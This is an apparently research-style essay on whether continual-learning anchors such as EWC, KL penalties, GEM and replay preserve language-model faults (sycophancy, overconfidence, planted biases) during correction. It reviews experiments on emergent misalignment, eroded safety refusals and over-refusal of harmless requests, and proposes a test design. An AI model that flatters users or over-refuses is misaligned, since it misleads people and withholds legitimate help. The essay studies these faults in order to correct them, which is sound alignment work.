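Matching logits protects overconfidence more than matching probabilities does. The penalty for moving the overconfident model from 95% to 75% is 44% of the penalty for moving the flattering model from 80% to 20% if the penalty is the squared change in log odds, and 17% if it is KL divergence. Buzzega and colleagues nevertheless report that DER improved calibration, possibly because it collects logits throughout training, not only from the finished model, and the earlier logits were less confident.

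Early logits can also be badly wrong, so Buzzega and colleagues proposed a second version, DER++, that adds the ordinary loss on the stored examples' labels. The labels have a limited effect on a confident error, because their pull on each logit has an upper limit, while the pull of the stored logits grows as the model's logits move away from them. If a stored answer has 99% confidence and the label contradicts it, the example on its own would lower the wrong answer's confidence only to about 97% with both added terms weighted at 0.5, a setting Buzzega and colleagues found to work well.

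### Replaying labelled examples

Replay with labels drops the old outputs and trains on stored examples alongside the new ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim M}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This formula contains no reference model. When the model is confidently wrong about an example, the added loss pushes its prediction strongly towards the label, whereas EWC with the empirical Fisher would resist the correction.

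Replay corrects errors only if the stored answers come from somewhere other than the old model. One replay method in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) generates artificial inputs and labels each with the old model's most likely answer. Applied to the flattering model, this method would make every label flattering and push agreement from 80% towards 100%. *Forgetting in Language Models* notes that language models can easily generate such replay data.

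A method can also use judgements of correctness to choose which outputs to store. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared a KL penalty with replaying the model's own successful solutions. On mathematics problems, replay retained more of what the model had learned during reinforcement learning, because the penalty's fixed reference model predated those successes.

### Forbidding only an increase in loss

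Gradient episodic memory (GEM) also stores labelled examples but uses them as a limit instead of a training target. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, minimise the new loss subject to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; M_k) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta^*; M_k) \quad \text{for every earlier task } k$$

where $M_k$ holds the examples from task $k$. They rejected the alternative of holding old predictions constant because it would have made improvement on old tasks impossible.

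Before each step, GEM compares the slope of the new loss, $g$, with the slope $g_k$ of the loss on each memory. If $g^\top g_k$ is negative, a step down the new loss would raise the old one, and GEM replaces the step with the nearest one that raises none of the old losses. A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, developed to save computation, checks only the average loss over all the memories. If its slope $g_{\text{ref}}$ conflicts with $g$, training uses

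$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

which removes the harmful part of the step and keeps the rest. Suppose a correction lowers the loss on stored honest replies by 0.2 and raises the loss on an equal number of tactful replies by 0.1. A-GEM allows it because the average falls, but GEM does not.

A model with two parameters can be pictured as a point on a map. Suppose the loss on the stored examples rises to the east, falls to the west and stays the same to the north and south. If the loss on the new data is lowest 3 units west and 4 north of the starting point, every step towards that minimum lowers the stored loss, and GEM allows the full move. If the minimum is 3 east and 4 north, GEM removes the eastward part of each step and the model ends up 4 north. An EWC penalty that acts only on east–west movement, and has the same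 curvature as the new loss, halves the east–west movement in both cases. The model ends up 1.5 west and 4 north in the first case, and 1.5 east and 4 north in the second.

GEM's check is slightly stricter than its formula, because it compares each step with the model's current loss. Once the model has improved on the stored examples, later steps cannot undo the improvement, as far as the slopes can predict. But GEM isn't designed to reduce the loss on those examples, so an error remains if nothing in the new data helps correct it. If the model already fits the stored labels as well as it can, moving in either direction raises the loss, so the limit permits little change.

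### "Do not change" and "do not get worse"

EWC, L2 anchoring, SI, LwF, the KL penalty and DER all penalize change. GEM restricts only changes that make the model worse, so it needs a standard for judging which changes those are. The table shows both approaches applied to the one-parameter example, with every penalty at strength 1. The stored examples are conversations about false beliefs, in which the replies are either all honest or all flattering.

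| Anchor | Flattering model (80%), new data at 20% | Honest model (20%), new data at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, by the formula | 50% | 50% |
| Matching the old probabilities | 50% | 50% |
| Replay, honest labels | 10% | 40% |
| GEM, honest labels | 20% | 20% |
| Replay, flattering labels | 60% | 90% |
| GEM, flattering labels | 80% | 80% |

With honest labels, GEM allows the whole correction and blocks all of the drift, which no setting of λ can achieve. With flattering labels, it does the reverse and is worse than EWC in both columns. GEM's performance depends on the labels because they determine which updates count as making the model worse.

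Those labels can be unreliable even when people try to judge carefully. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one set of summaries. Models trained on the labellers' choices learned to summarise articles mostly by copying whole sentences, perhaps because labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If a developer stored such summaries as correct examples, GEM would hinder later training that taught the model to paraphrase.

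## Experiments on whether anchored models keep their faults

The one-parameter examples predict that an anchor preserves a model's faults along with its good behaviour. Experiments broadly support this prediction. Image classifiers and language models keep more of both when the anchor is stronger. The evidence on EWC is more mixed, because EWC sometimes constrains a language model too weakly to preserve much of either. No one appears to have published an experiment on correcting a sycophantic or miscalibrated language model anchored with EWC. The closest evidence comes from studies of biases in classifiers, side effects of fine-tuning and attempts to preserve refusals.

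### Planted bias in image classifiers

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, gave image classifiers a known fault and tested whether it survived further training. For one set of tasks, they turned some small photographs grey to make colour a clue to the class, using seven levels of bias. At the mildest level, half of each class's images were grey, so colour was no help in identifying the class. At the most severe, 99% of the images in some classes were grey and 99% in the others were in colour, so a network could score well in training by checking for colour and ignoring the object.

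Lee and colleagues measured the fault by taking the test images that a network classified correctly, switching each between grey and colour, and counting how many it then got wrong. They also used face photographs from the CelebA collection, where the task was to judge whether a person was young and the misleading cue was gender, and compared accuracy between men and women. A third set of tasks used larger photographs and the watermarks that networks tend to associate with cartons.

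In the main experiment, the first of two tasks had either balanced or heavily biased data, and the second always had balanced data. Lee and colleagues trained networks with plain fine-tuning and with several continual-learning methods, including EWC and LwF. They ran each method at many strengths, with λ for EWC ranging from one to a billion, and ranked the runs by how much they favoured retaining the old task over learning the new one.

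Networks with a biased first task generally showed more bias on the second than networks with an unbiased first task, and the gap widened as the methods favoured the old task more. Poor learning of the second task does not explain the gap, because the networks compared were at similar positions in the ranking. For EWC, Lee and colleagues also found that networks represented grey and coloured versions of the second task's images more differently when the penalty was stronger and the first task more biased.

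The face experiment is the closest parallel to correcting a fault. In both tasks, the network had to judge whether a person was young, but one task used smiling faces and the other non-smiling faces. Plain fine-tuning on balanced faces removed the gender bias left by the first task, but most networks trained to remember that task kept some of it. The anchors therefore hindered a correction that the balanced data could otherwise make.

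Such a bias can last through many later tasks. In a series of ten photograph tasks, the colour bias learned from the first was still measurable after nine balanced tasks, especially in the runs that favoured old tasks. With LwF, the bias on a balanced fifth task increased with the number of biased tasks before it. Networks trained with EWC or replay that learned a gender bias from one set of faces and a smiling bias from another carried both biases into a third set.

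Anchoring also limited the spread of new bias. When the first task was balanced and the second was biased, the new bias spread to the first task's images most under plain fine-tuning and least when the network was frozen. This matches the formula, in which the same setting blocks both the repair of old faults and the addition of new ones. The experiment shows the direction of both effects but doesn't test whether they are equal in size.

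The new bias also reached the old task in the watermark tasks, but a general tendency to favour recently learned classes hid it in the total share of changed answers. In networks trained with replay, adding a watermark changed about 29% of the correct answers on the first task whether or not the second task had included cartons. When the second task had included them, 5.7% of the answers changed specifically to "carton".

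### Retraining the last layer

Lee and colleagues leave the anchoring penalty unchanged and correct the network after the last task by retraining only its final layer. They retrain it on a small set of images stored during training, with equal numbers from each combination of class and bias group, such as grey and coloured pictures of the same kind of object. The table gives results for a series of ten photograph tasks with randomly chosen levels of bias, using 2,000 stored images, or 20 per class. In the table, bias is the share of correct answers that change when the colour does.

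| Method | Accuracy | Bias | Accuracy after retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 52.0% | 47.4% | 30.4% |
| EWC | 35.6% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 28.5% |
| LwF | 59.6% | 28.0% | 66.9% | 16.8% |
| Replay | 60.8% | 25.5% | 65.0% | 17.6% |

Some of the improvement comes from training on old images again, which is why accuracy rises as well. But replay already trains on stored images, and its bias still fell by about eight points, so the balance of the set matters too. The table doesn't reliably show which anchor preserves the most bias, because a network that has partly forgotten a class may change its prediction after any alteration to the image. This would inflate the bias figures for fine-tuning and EWC.

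The remedy worked less well on faces. In a series of eight tasks with 640 stored images, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 37.5 to 30.5 points with replay, and from 36.3 to 32.7 with EWC. The EWC change is well within the variation between runs. Combining EWC with Group DRO, a method that trains hardest on whichever group the model performs worst on, reduced the gap to 21.8 points but lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%.

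Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the network's earlier layers can remain biased after the final layer is repaired. The remedy also requires someone to identify the bias and label images by it, which they could not do for the watermarks in their training data. The balanced set provides information that the anchoring penalty lacks about which learned behavior is wrong.

When the bias was discovered after training on both tasks, retraining with Group DRO reduced it but sharply lowered accuracy on the first task. Correcting a bias can therefore cause forgetting, which gives developers a reason to keep the anchoring penalty on during the correction.

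### EWC during a correction

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, studied language classifiers that read a claim and a Wikipedia passage and decided whether the passage supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle it. The models had learned to rely on the claim's wording, which often indicates the answer in the training data. To remove this shortcut, Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned the models on about 700 examples in which each claim appears once with a supporting passage and once with a refuting one, so the wording alone doesn't indicate the answer.

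The table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on the original test and on a balanced test built the same way as the correction data.

| Training | BERT, original | BERT, balanced | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| With L2 anchoring | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
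| With EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

With EWC, BERT kept 84% of the improvement that plain fine-tuning gave on the balanced test and avoided 42% of the loss on the original one. For RoBERTa, the figures were 89% and 47%. The penalty therefore weakened the correction, but it protected the old skill considerably more than the old fault. Thorne and Vlachos varied the settings and found that, for the same improvement on the balanced test, EWC consistently reduced accuracy on the original task less than plain fine-tuning did.

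This result is better than the one-parameter formula would suggest, but the formula assumes that skill and fault depend on the same parameter. Here much of the forgetting was a side effect of the correction data, which contained only two of the three possible answers, so the models drifted away from the third. A penalty can resist that drift without restoring the shortcut. The result resembles the two-parameter example, in which EWC preserved some tact while allowing most of the correction.

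The choice of λ also favoured the correction. Thorne and Vlachos picked the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out parts of the correction data, which rules out any λ strong enough to block the correction. They recomputed the empirical Fisher weights before each pass through the data, whereas standard EWC keeps the weights fixed.

Even the old skill is hard to measure, because the original test has the same flaw as the original training data, so a model can still get answers right by guessing from wording. Some of the accuracy that EWC preserved may therefore come from this shortcut.

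In another experiment, Thorne and Vlachos trained an older kind of network on numerical reasoning problems that it handled badly. Its accuracy on its original task fell from 77.9% to 75.4% without EWC, but only to 76.8% with EWC. However, the network needed more examples to learn the new skill with EWC. This would matter most to a developer with few corrected examples.

### Language models under a KL penalty

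Most evidence from current language models concerns the KL penalty. Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, hallucination and stereotyping. They tested sycophancy with 3,975 two-answer questions, counting how often the model favoured the answer that matched the user's stated opinion.

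Nothing in the training data was meant to improve these behaviours, but 28 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour improved, while 30 got worse and two did not change. The average change was about five percentage points and the largest was 26. Most changes were small, and only 18 were clearly larger than five points.

Elcock and colleagues define corrigibility as accepting correction or shutdown by authorised operators, but their scoring table marks a lower rate of accepting modification as better. If the scoring is reversed by mistake, that probably affects only four of the 60 results, so the balance between good and bad would still be nearly even.

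Elcock and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models, each with three billion parameters, using a KL penalty at three strengths. They scored 112 finer-grained results and classed a change as clear if it was statistically larger than five points.

| KL coefficient β | Average change in behaviour | Clear changes, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
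| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The strongest penalty roughly halved the average change, and beneficial changes shrank as well as harmful ones. This is direct evidence that a KL penalty on a language model can undo improvements. It does not show that the penalty limited both kinds of change equally, because the average combines them and some behaviours did not move steadily back towards the starting point as β rose. Elcock and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

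A fault can persist for reasons other than the anchor. The same study used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct solutions, with a KL coefficient of only 0.005. The average change was 1.5 points, and 47 of the 60 results stayed within five points of the starting model. Training that has little to do with sycophancy may leave it unchanged. An experiment on anchoring therefore needs training data that would remove the fault if there were no anchor.

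Results also depend on when the model is tested. In an example that Elcock and colleagues give from ordinary fine-tuning, sycophancy got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from where they started. A developer who tested only at the end would have missed most of the damage, and would have been wrong to infer from the recovery that the model had returned to its earlier state.

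Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defence against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. The penalty was effective at preventing the wider harm, but models trained with it did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour very different from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues describe the penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change". A KL penalty would resist the correction of an error for the same reason if it required an equally large change, although the arithmetic task did not itself involve correcting an error.

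### How loosely EWC can hold a language model

Alssum and colleagues found that EWC often constrains language models less than a strong KL penalty does, which makes its effect on faults harder to predict. They applied several anchors to their safety-trained LLaMA2-7B while fine-tuning it on harmless tasks. The table gives the rate of harmful replies, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, with the score on the new task in brackets.

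| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |

After training on mathematics, the EWC model still gave harmful replies to 45% of the prompts. On code, EWC preserved refusals much better, but the model lost more than half of its new skill. The same penalty can therefore be too weak for one task and too strong for another. A-GEM and Dark Experience Replay had the advantage of 250 to 500 stored safety examples, but LwF stored none and still did far better than EWC on mathematics.

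In the mathematics run, the penalty barely constrained the model, so a penalty too weak to preserve refusals was plausibly also too weak to preserve sycophancy. This may not hold for the code run, where the penalty blocked half of a new skill and could have blocked a correction as well.

The results might also depend on how Alssum and colleagues estimated the Fisher weights. They describe a parameter's weight as reflecting how sensitive the loss is to it, which fits the label-based version. If they used that version, refusals the model had learned thoroughly would have received almost no weight. EWC's weak preservation of refusals would then be a poor guide to how well it preserves faults that contradict the labels. But the reference data here were safety examples, so sycophancy would have had little weight except through parameters it shares with refusing.

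A Fisher penalty can be part of a much stronger defence. *AlignGuard-LoRA* reports that standard fine-tuning reduced a model's accuracy in refusing unsafe requests from 91% to 71.4%, while its own method kept accuracy at 92.3% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by less than 1%. The method also separates alignment-sensitive directions from the rest of the update and discourages interference between the two, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the Fisher penalty alone. The result covers only retained refusals and does not show whether faults were retained too.

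Alssum and colleagues also measured a fault of safety training, the refusal of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. After fine-tuning on mathematics data mixed with 10% harmful examples, the model refused 1.3% of such requests without an anchor, 3.0% with LwF and 14.4% with Dark Experience Replay. Alssum and colleagues attribute the high figure to the extra safety examples that Dark Experience Replay trains on. They are probably right, since the model trained with LwF, which anchors to the same safety-trained model without those examples, refused far less often. The comparison includes neither EWC nor the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so it cannot establish how much over-caution any anchor preserved.

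The nearest test of EWC's effect on calibration measures drift. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a series of legal, academic and news tasks. They measured accuracy and coverage, which is how often the model's set of candidate answers contains the right one. The set included every answer whose probability passed a threshold, which they had chosen to give 90% coverage. If later training changes the model's probabilities, coverage at the old threshold falls.

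Without an anchor, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8.3 points and coverage by 33.1. With EWC at λ = 1,000, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and coverage by 28.5. The penalty halved the forgetting but barely limited the movement of the probabilities, which the Fisher weights are supposed to measure. With the other nine continual-learning methods, coverage fell by 23 to 30 points. Choosing a new threshold for each task after every round of training reduced the coverage loss to 1.8 points, so the models' outputs still contained useful information about their uncertainty.

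An anchor this loose would probably do little to stop a developer from correcting overconfidence. But Shihab and colleagues didn't try such a correction, and they didn't start from a model chosen for its miscalibration. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study using image and game data, found that continual-learning methods do not reliably produce calibrated models, but it tested replay methods, not EWC.

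### A test for sycophancy

A direct test would make two copies of one language model, one sycophantic and one honest, and push each towards the other's behaviour under the same penalty. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several thousand false beliefs that the model recognises as false when asked neutrally. For each, write one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Set 2,000 beliefs aside for testing.
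2. Fine-tune one copy on replies of which 80% agree and the other on replies of which 80% correct, until they agree with about 80% and 20% of the test beliefs.
3. Compute Fisher weights for each copy on the same prompts.
4. Fine-tune the sycophantic copy on mostly honest replies and the honest copy on mostly flattering ones, once without a penalty and then at several values of λ.
5. Measure agreement with the test beliefs at regular intervals, since sycophancy can worsen and recover during training.

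The quantity to compare is resistance, the share of the change that the penalty prevents:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\Delta_\lambda}{\Delta_0}$$

Here $\Delta_\lambda$ is the change in the log odds of agreeing under penalty strength λ, and $\Delta_0$ is the change without a penalty. The one-parameter formula gives $R = \lambda F/(h + \lambda F)$. The table applies this formula to the 80/20 example with λ = 1 and $h$ = 0.16. The table includes GEM because a working test should detect a difference there.

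| Anchor | Resistance to correcting the sycophantic copy | Resistance to corrupting the honest copy |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, true Fisher | 50% | 50% |
| L2 anchoring, α = 0.16 | 50% | 50% |
| EWC, empirical Fisher, all labels honest | 80% | 20% |
| EWC, empirical Fisher, all labels flattering | 20% | 80% |
| GEM, all labels honest | 0% | 100% |

With honest labels, the empirical Fisher gives the sycophantic copy a weight of 0.64 and the honest copy a weight of 0.04. With flattering labels, the two weights swap. If the labels match each copy's own mix of replies, both copies' resistance returns to 50%.

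Both copies should have the same λ and keep their Fisher weights at the original size, since a difference in size is part of what the test should detect. A second comparison could rescale the weights to the same total, to show whether any asymmetry comes from their size or from how they are distributed across parameters. The range of λ also matters. In the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, EWC was nearly inactive on one task and severely harmful on another, and equal resistance would mean little in either condition. A sensible range would reduce the loss of some third behaviour, such as refusals, by between a quarter and three quarters.

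Experiments should also vary the share of opposing data, because an anchor can resist a small share and then fail abruptly at a larger one. Alssum and colleagues found that LwF kept the rate of harmful replies at 2.7% when harmful examples made up 10% of their mathematics data, but the rate jumped to 55.6% when they made up 20%. A correction might likewise have almost no effect until the share of honest replies passes some level.

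Honesty and flattery may differ in ways unrelated to the penalty. The model already encodes that the beliefs are false, so returning to honesty might require a smaller change than abandoning it. Dividing by the change measured without the penalty removes part of this difference. A further control would repeat the experiment with a habit that is neither right nor wrong, such as giving distances in miles or kilometres. If resistance is equal for the two units but unequal for honesty and flattery, something related to truth is affecting the result.

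The materials mostly exist. *MONICA* (2025) lists several fine-tuning methods for reducing sycophancy, including one that trains on dialogues in which the user pushes back. The sycophantic copy would need direct training on flattering replies, because rewarding flattery can be too weak to produce measurable side effects. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), two rounds of rewarding flattery changed Qwen3-8B's average calibration error by only 0.006, which could easily be chance. The paper suggests direct training as the next step.

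Measuring agreement on 2,000 beliefs gives a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with five for a set of 100. Variation between training runs would probably be larger, so each setting needs at least five runs. Three values of λ for each of the four penalties, plus GEM and unpenalised training, make 14 settings, so the two copies would need 140 runs. Shihab and colleagues used about 2,400 processor-hours, which would allow about 17 for each run.

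### Extending the test to overconfidence and natural faults

A similar experiment could compare an overconfident model with a calibrated one. The formula predicts that the model that is 95% confident and 75% accurate would resist recalibration much less than a calibrated model would resist becoming overconfident. Schwarz and colleagues observed that EWC favours more deterministic behaviour, which suggests the opposite. Measuring resistance in both models would show which is right.

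The correction can use the method in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a model's confidence on four-option questions towards an estimate of how often the model is right. The evaluation should record both the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which the Fisher weights describe directly, and the confidence it states in words, which users see.

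*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, with right answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale. Fully recalibrating the 95/75 model, which states 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time, would improve its score by only four points, from 22.8 to 18.8. This version of the experiment would therefore need more questions or a more overconfident model to detect the effect.

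Planted faults may also depend on fewer or different parameters than faults that arise during preference training. The experiment should therefore be repeated on a released model whose sycophancy was not planted, using multi-turn arguments as well as single questions. Such a model has no honest version for comparison, but the developer can make one by correcting the model without a penalty. The developer can then measure how strongly EWC resists training the sycophantic model to be honest and training the honest one to be sycophantic.

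## What a correctness-aware anchor would need

A correctness-aware anchor would resist drift from behaviour judged correct and leave behaviour judged incorrect free to change. EWC with the true Fisher cannot do this, because its penalty is the same whether the model's answers are true or false. The penalty would have to include judgements of correctness, though these alone would not be enough.

### Six requirements

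The verdicts on correctness must come from outside the reference model's outputs. If the model's own answers decide what counts as correct, its errors will count as correct too. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics data in which the answers to one group of questions, mostly about percentages and fractions, were 25% too high. After 200 steps, they began using the model's own answers to choose between the true and the inflated answer for some of these questions. Accuracy on the group fell from 67% to 31% in the first 200 steps and to 13% by step 1,700. The planted errors started the decline, and the feedback could not reverse it because the model's inflated answers now counted as support for the inflated labels. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

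Outside judgments of correctness can also be unreliable. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to users' false beliefs. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the error. A developer who used such a reward model to judge correctness would protect the replies that agree with the false belief on those prompts.

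The verdicts must also cover cases in which a shortcut would give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using images in which the beam had entered from the front for every enlarged heart and from the back for every normal one. The network was 97.9% accurate on other images with this pattern and about 40% accurate when the pattern was reversed. The training labels were all correct, but none belonged to an image with the reversed pattern. An anchor that relied on those labels would have treated the network's use of beam direction as correct and protected it.

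More verdicts do not help if none of them cover the area where the error lies. In a simulated search for the best experimental conditions, Zhang and colleagues' system ranked a poor region above a better one it had neglected. Ten accurate measurements at random locations corrected the ranking in none of 19 runs. One measurement from the neglected region corrected it in 13 runs, and five corrected it in all 19. In matched runs where the original ranking was right, none of these measurements overturned it.

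The anchor would also need to free an error without freeing good behaviour that shares its parameters. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions that it had answered by inventing something unconnected with anything it had learned about the subject. The training data also included 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, with those answers unchanged. After training, the model refused 82% of new questions of the first kind, but it also refused 29.5% of new questions that it had answered correctly before training.

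How well an error can be separated from good behaviour may depend on the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations when it agreed with false claims and when it agreed with true ones. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical). By layer 25, the similarity was only 0.07. Shifting the activations along the later direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more false claims and barely affected its agreement with true ones. An anchor that freed the early layers would therefore probably loosen both kinds of agreement, while one that freed the right directions in later layers might loosen only the sycophantic kind.

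The resistance must be one-sided, because good behaviour can usually improve. Suppose a model corrects false beliefs 80% of the time and new data would raise this to 95%. An EWC penalty with λ = 1 would stop it at about 85%, even if every verdict said that correcting the user was right. Shapira and colleagues derive a one-sided rule for reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Their rule changes the reward to

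$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \kappa(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \kappa(x) = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the reply agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing and correcting replies. The deduction $\kappa$ is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward one point higher for flattery, ordinary training would raise the flattering model's agreement rate from 80% to 92%, but the rule keeps it at 80%. If the reward is higher for honesty, the deduction is zero and flattery falls as it would without the rule. Shapira and colleagues proved that this is the smallest correction that works, as measured by KL divergence, but they did not test it in training. The rule also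 needs a detector of agreement and a source that identifies which beliefs are false.

A developer also needs a rule for behaviour that nobody has judged. If such behaviour gets no protection, a developer who has judged only factual answers may lose the model's refusals. Full protection preserves every undiscovered fault. A compromise is to protect unjudged behaviour weakly, adjusting the strength to what later training is likely to do to it. Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages refusals, so they should have strong protection by default. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, however, fine-tuning on mathematics and programming improved almost as many untargeted behaviours as it harmed, which makes strong protection harder to justify for other unjudged behaviour.

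Finally, the developer must be able to revise verdicts. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes how malicious apps evolve to evade detection, so detectors have to adapt. A verdict that a certain behaviour is harmless can therefore become outdated. A developer who has kept only the total Fisher weights cannot subtract the outdated verdict's share. Storing each example's share separately would take about 14 gigabytes per example for a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per number. It takes less storage to keep the reference model, the inputs and the verdicts, and recompute the weights when a verdict changes.

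### A Fisher weight from correct examples only

The simplest candidate for a correctness-aware anchor is EWC with the faulty examples filtered out:

$$F_i^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n\,F_{i,n}$$

$F_{i,n}$ is input $n$'s contribution to the true Fisher weight of parameter $i$. The verdict $c_n$ is 1 if the judge accepts the model's usual answer to that input and 0 if not. A parameter that affects only flattery gets a weight of zero and can move freely, as it would if the developer had left flattery out of the reference data.

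The filter fails when one parameter serves both good and bad behaviour. Suppose a parameter raises the log odds of tact and of flattery equally, and each behaviour contributes 0.16 to its weight. Both start at 80%, and the new data aim at 20% flattery, with a curvature of 0.16 as before. With λ = 1, the results are:

| Examples used for the weight | Weight | Flattery | Tact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 61% | 61% |
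| Only those judged correct | 0.16 | 50% | 50% |
| None (no penalty) | 0 | 20% | 20% |

Filtering out incorrect examples halves the parameter's anchoring weight but does not remove it. Training can then correct slightly more of the error, but tact suffers by the same amount because the parameter has only one weight for everything it does. Even this small effect depends on dividing by $N$, the total number of examples. If half the examples are correct and the developer divides by the number of correct ones instead, the weight returns to 0.32 and the filter has no effect.

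A developer could also make the filter counterproductive by applying it to sampled answers instead of whole questions. In the medicines example, where the model gives "yes" 80% of the time, the "yes" answers contribute 0.032 to the true Fisher and the "no" answers 0.128. A filter that keeps only true answers therefore produces a weight of 0.032 if "yes" is true and 0.128 if "no" is true, so the penalty holds the model's preferred answer four times as firmly when that answer is wrong. This happens because the model's rarer answer has the steeper slope. The ratio equals the model's odds on its preferred answer, so at 99% confidence it is 99.

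The penalty still fails to meet two other requirements, because it is two-sided and gives unjudged examples no weight unless the developer assigns them a $c_n$ between 0 and 1. An anchor that compares outputs could deal better with shared parameters, because it would let such a parameter move as long as other parameters kept the answers to correctly handled prompts the same.

### Why not train on the verdicts?

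When a fault is known and easy to detect, a developer who has verdicts can train on them directly and doesn't need a correctness-aware anchor. Shapira and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to reduce sycophancy with a reliable detector of agreement, since training can penalise whatever the detector flags.

Zhang and colleagues repaired an image classifier in much the same way. They had added a small marker to photographs of cars, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of a car. Adding the marker to other images changed 33.5% of its predictions. They continued training on clean photographs of cars and marked images of other things, with their true labels. The share of changed predictions fell to about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48% to 81%. Training on the same images without the marker helped much less. The targeted training did no evident harm to a network that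 had never learned the fault.

Direct training is harder when a verdict rejects an answer without supplying a better one. Suppose a model gives 60% to a wrong birthplace, 30% to another wrong one and 10% to the right one. Training that removes only the first answer and leaves the odds between the others unchanged ends at 75% for the second wrong answer and 25% for the right one. With an automatic checker, as in much of mathematics, training can keep sampling until an answer passes, but a person who knows only that the first birthplace is wrong can't check the others.

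Verdicts are also scarce, and even plentiful labels contain less information than the old model's outputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting points. Each misclassified about 30% of the test images, and 6.4% of the test images were ones that the first network got right and the second got wrong. Giving extra weight in training to images that the first network had classified correctly reduced this share only to 5.7%. Training the second network to match the first one's raw outputs, with more weight where the first was right, reduced it to 2.4% and hardly changed overall accuracy.

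On a second image collection, of plants and animals, extra weight on the labels raised the share of newly wrong images from 7.8% to 11.1%, whereas matching the old model's outputs cut it to 2.7%. The benefit may be smaller in fine-tuning, which starts from the old model instead of a random point. But the old outputs helped even though every training image in these experiments had a label, so they should be more useful for a language model, where most behaviour has no label.

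The objection therefore holds if verdicts are plentiful, come with good answers and cover everything worth protecting. A company correcting a chatbot may meet the first two conditions for one fault, such as false beliefs about traffic lights, but it won't meet the third, because training on those examples can affect behaviour that nobody thought to judge.

### Could the model judge itself?

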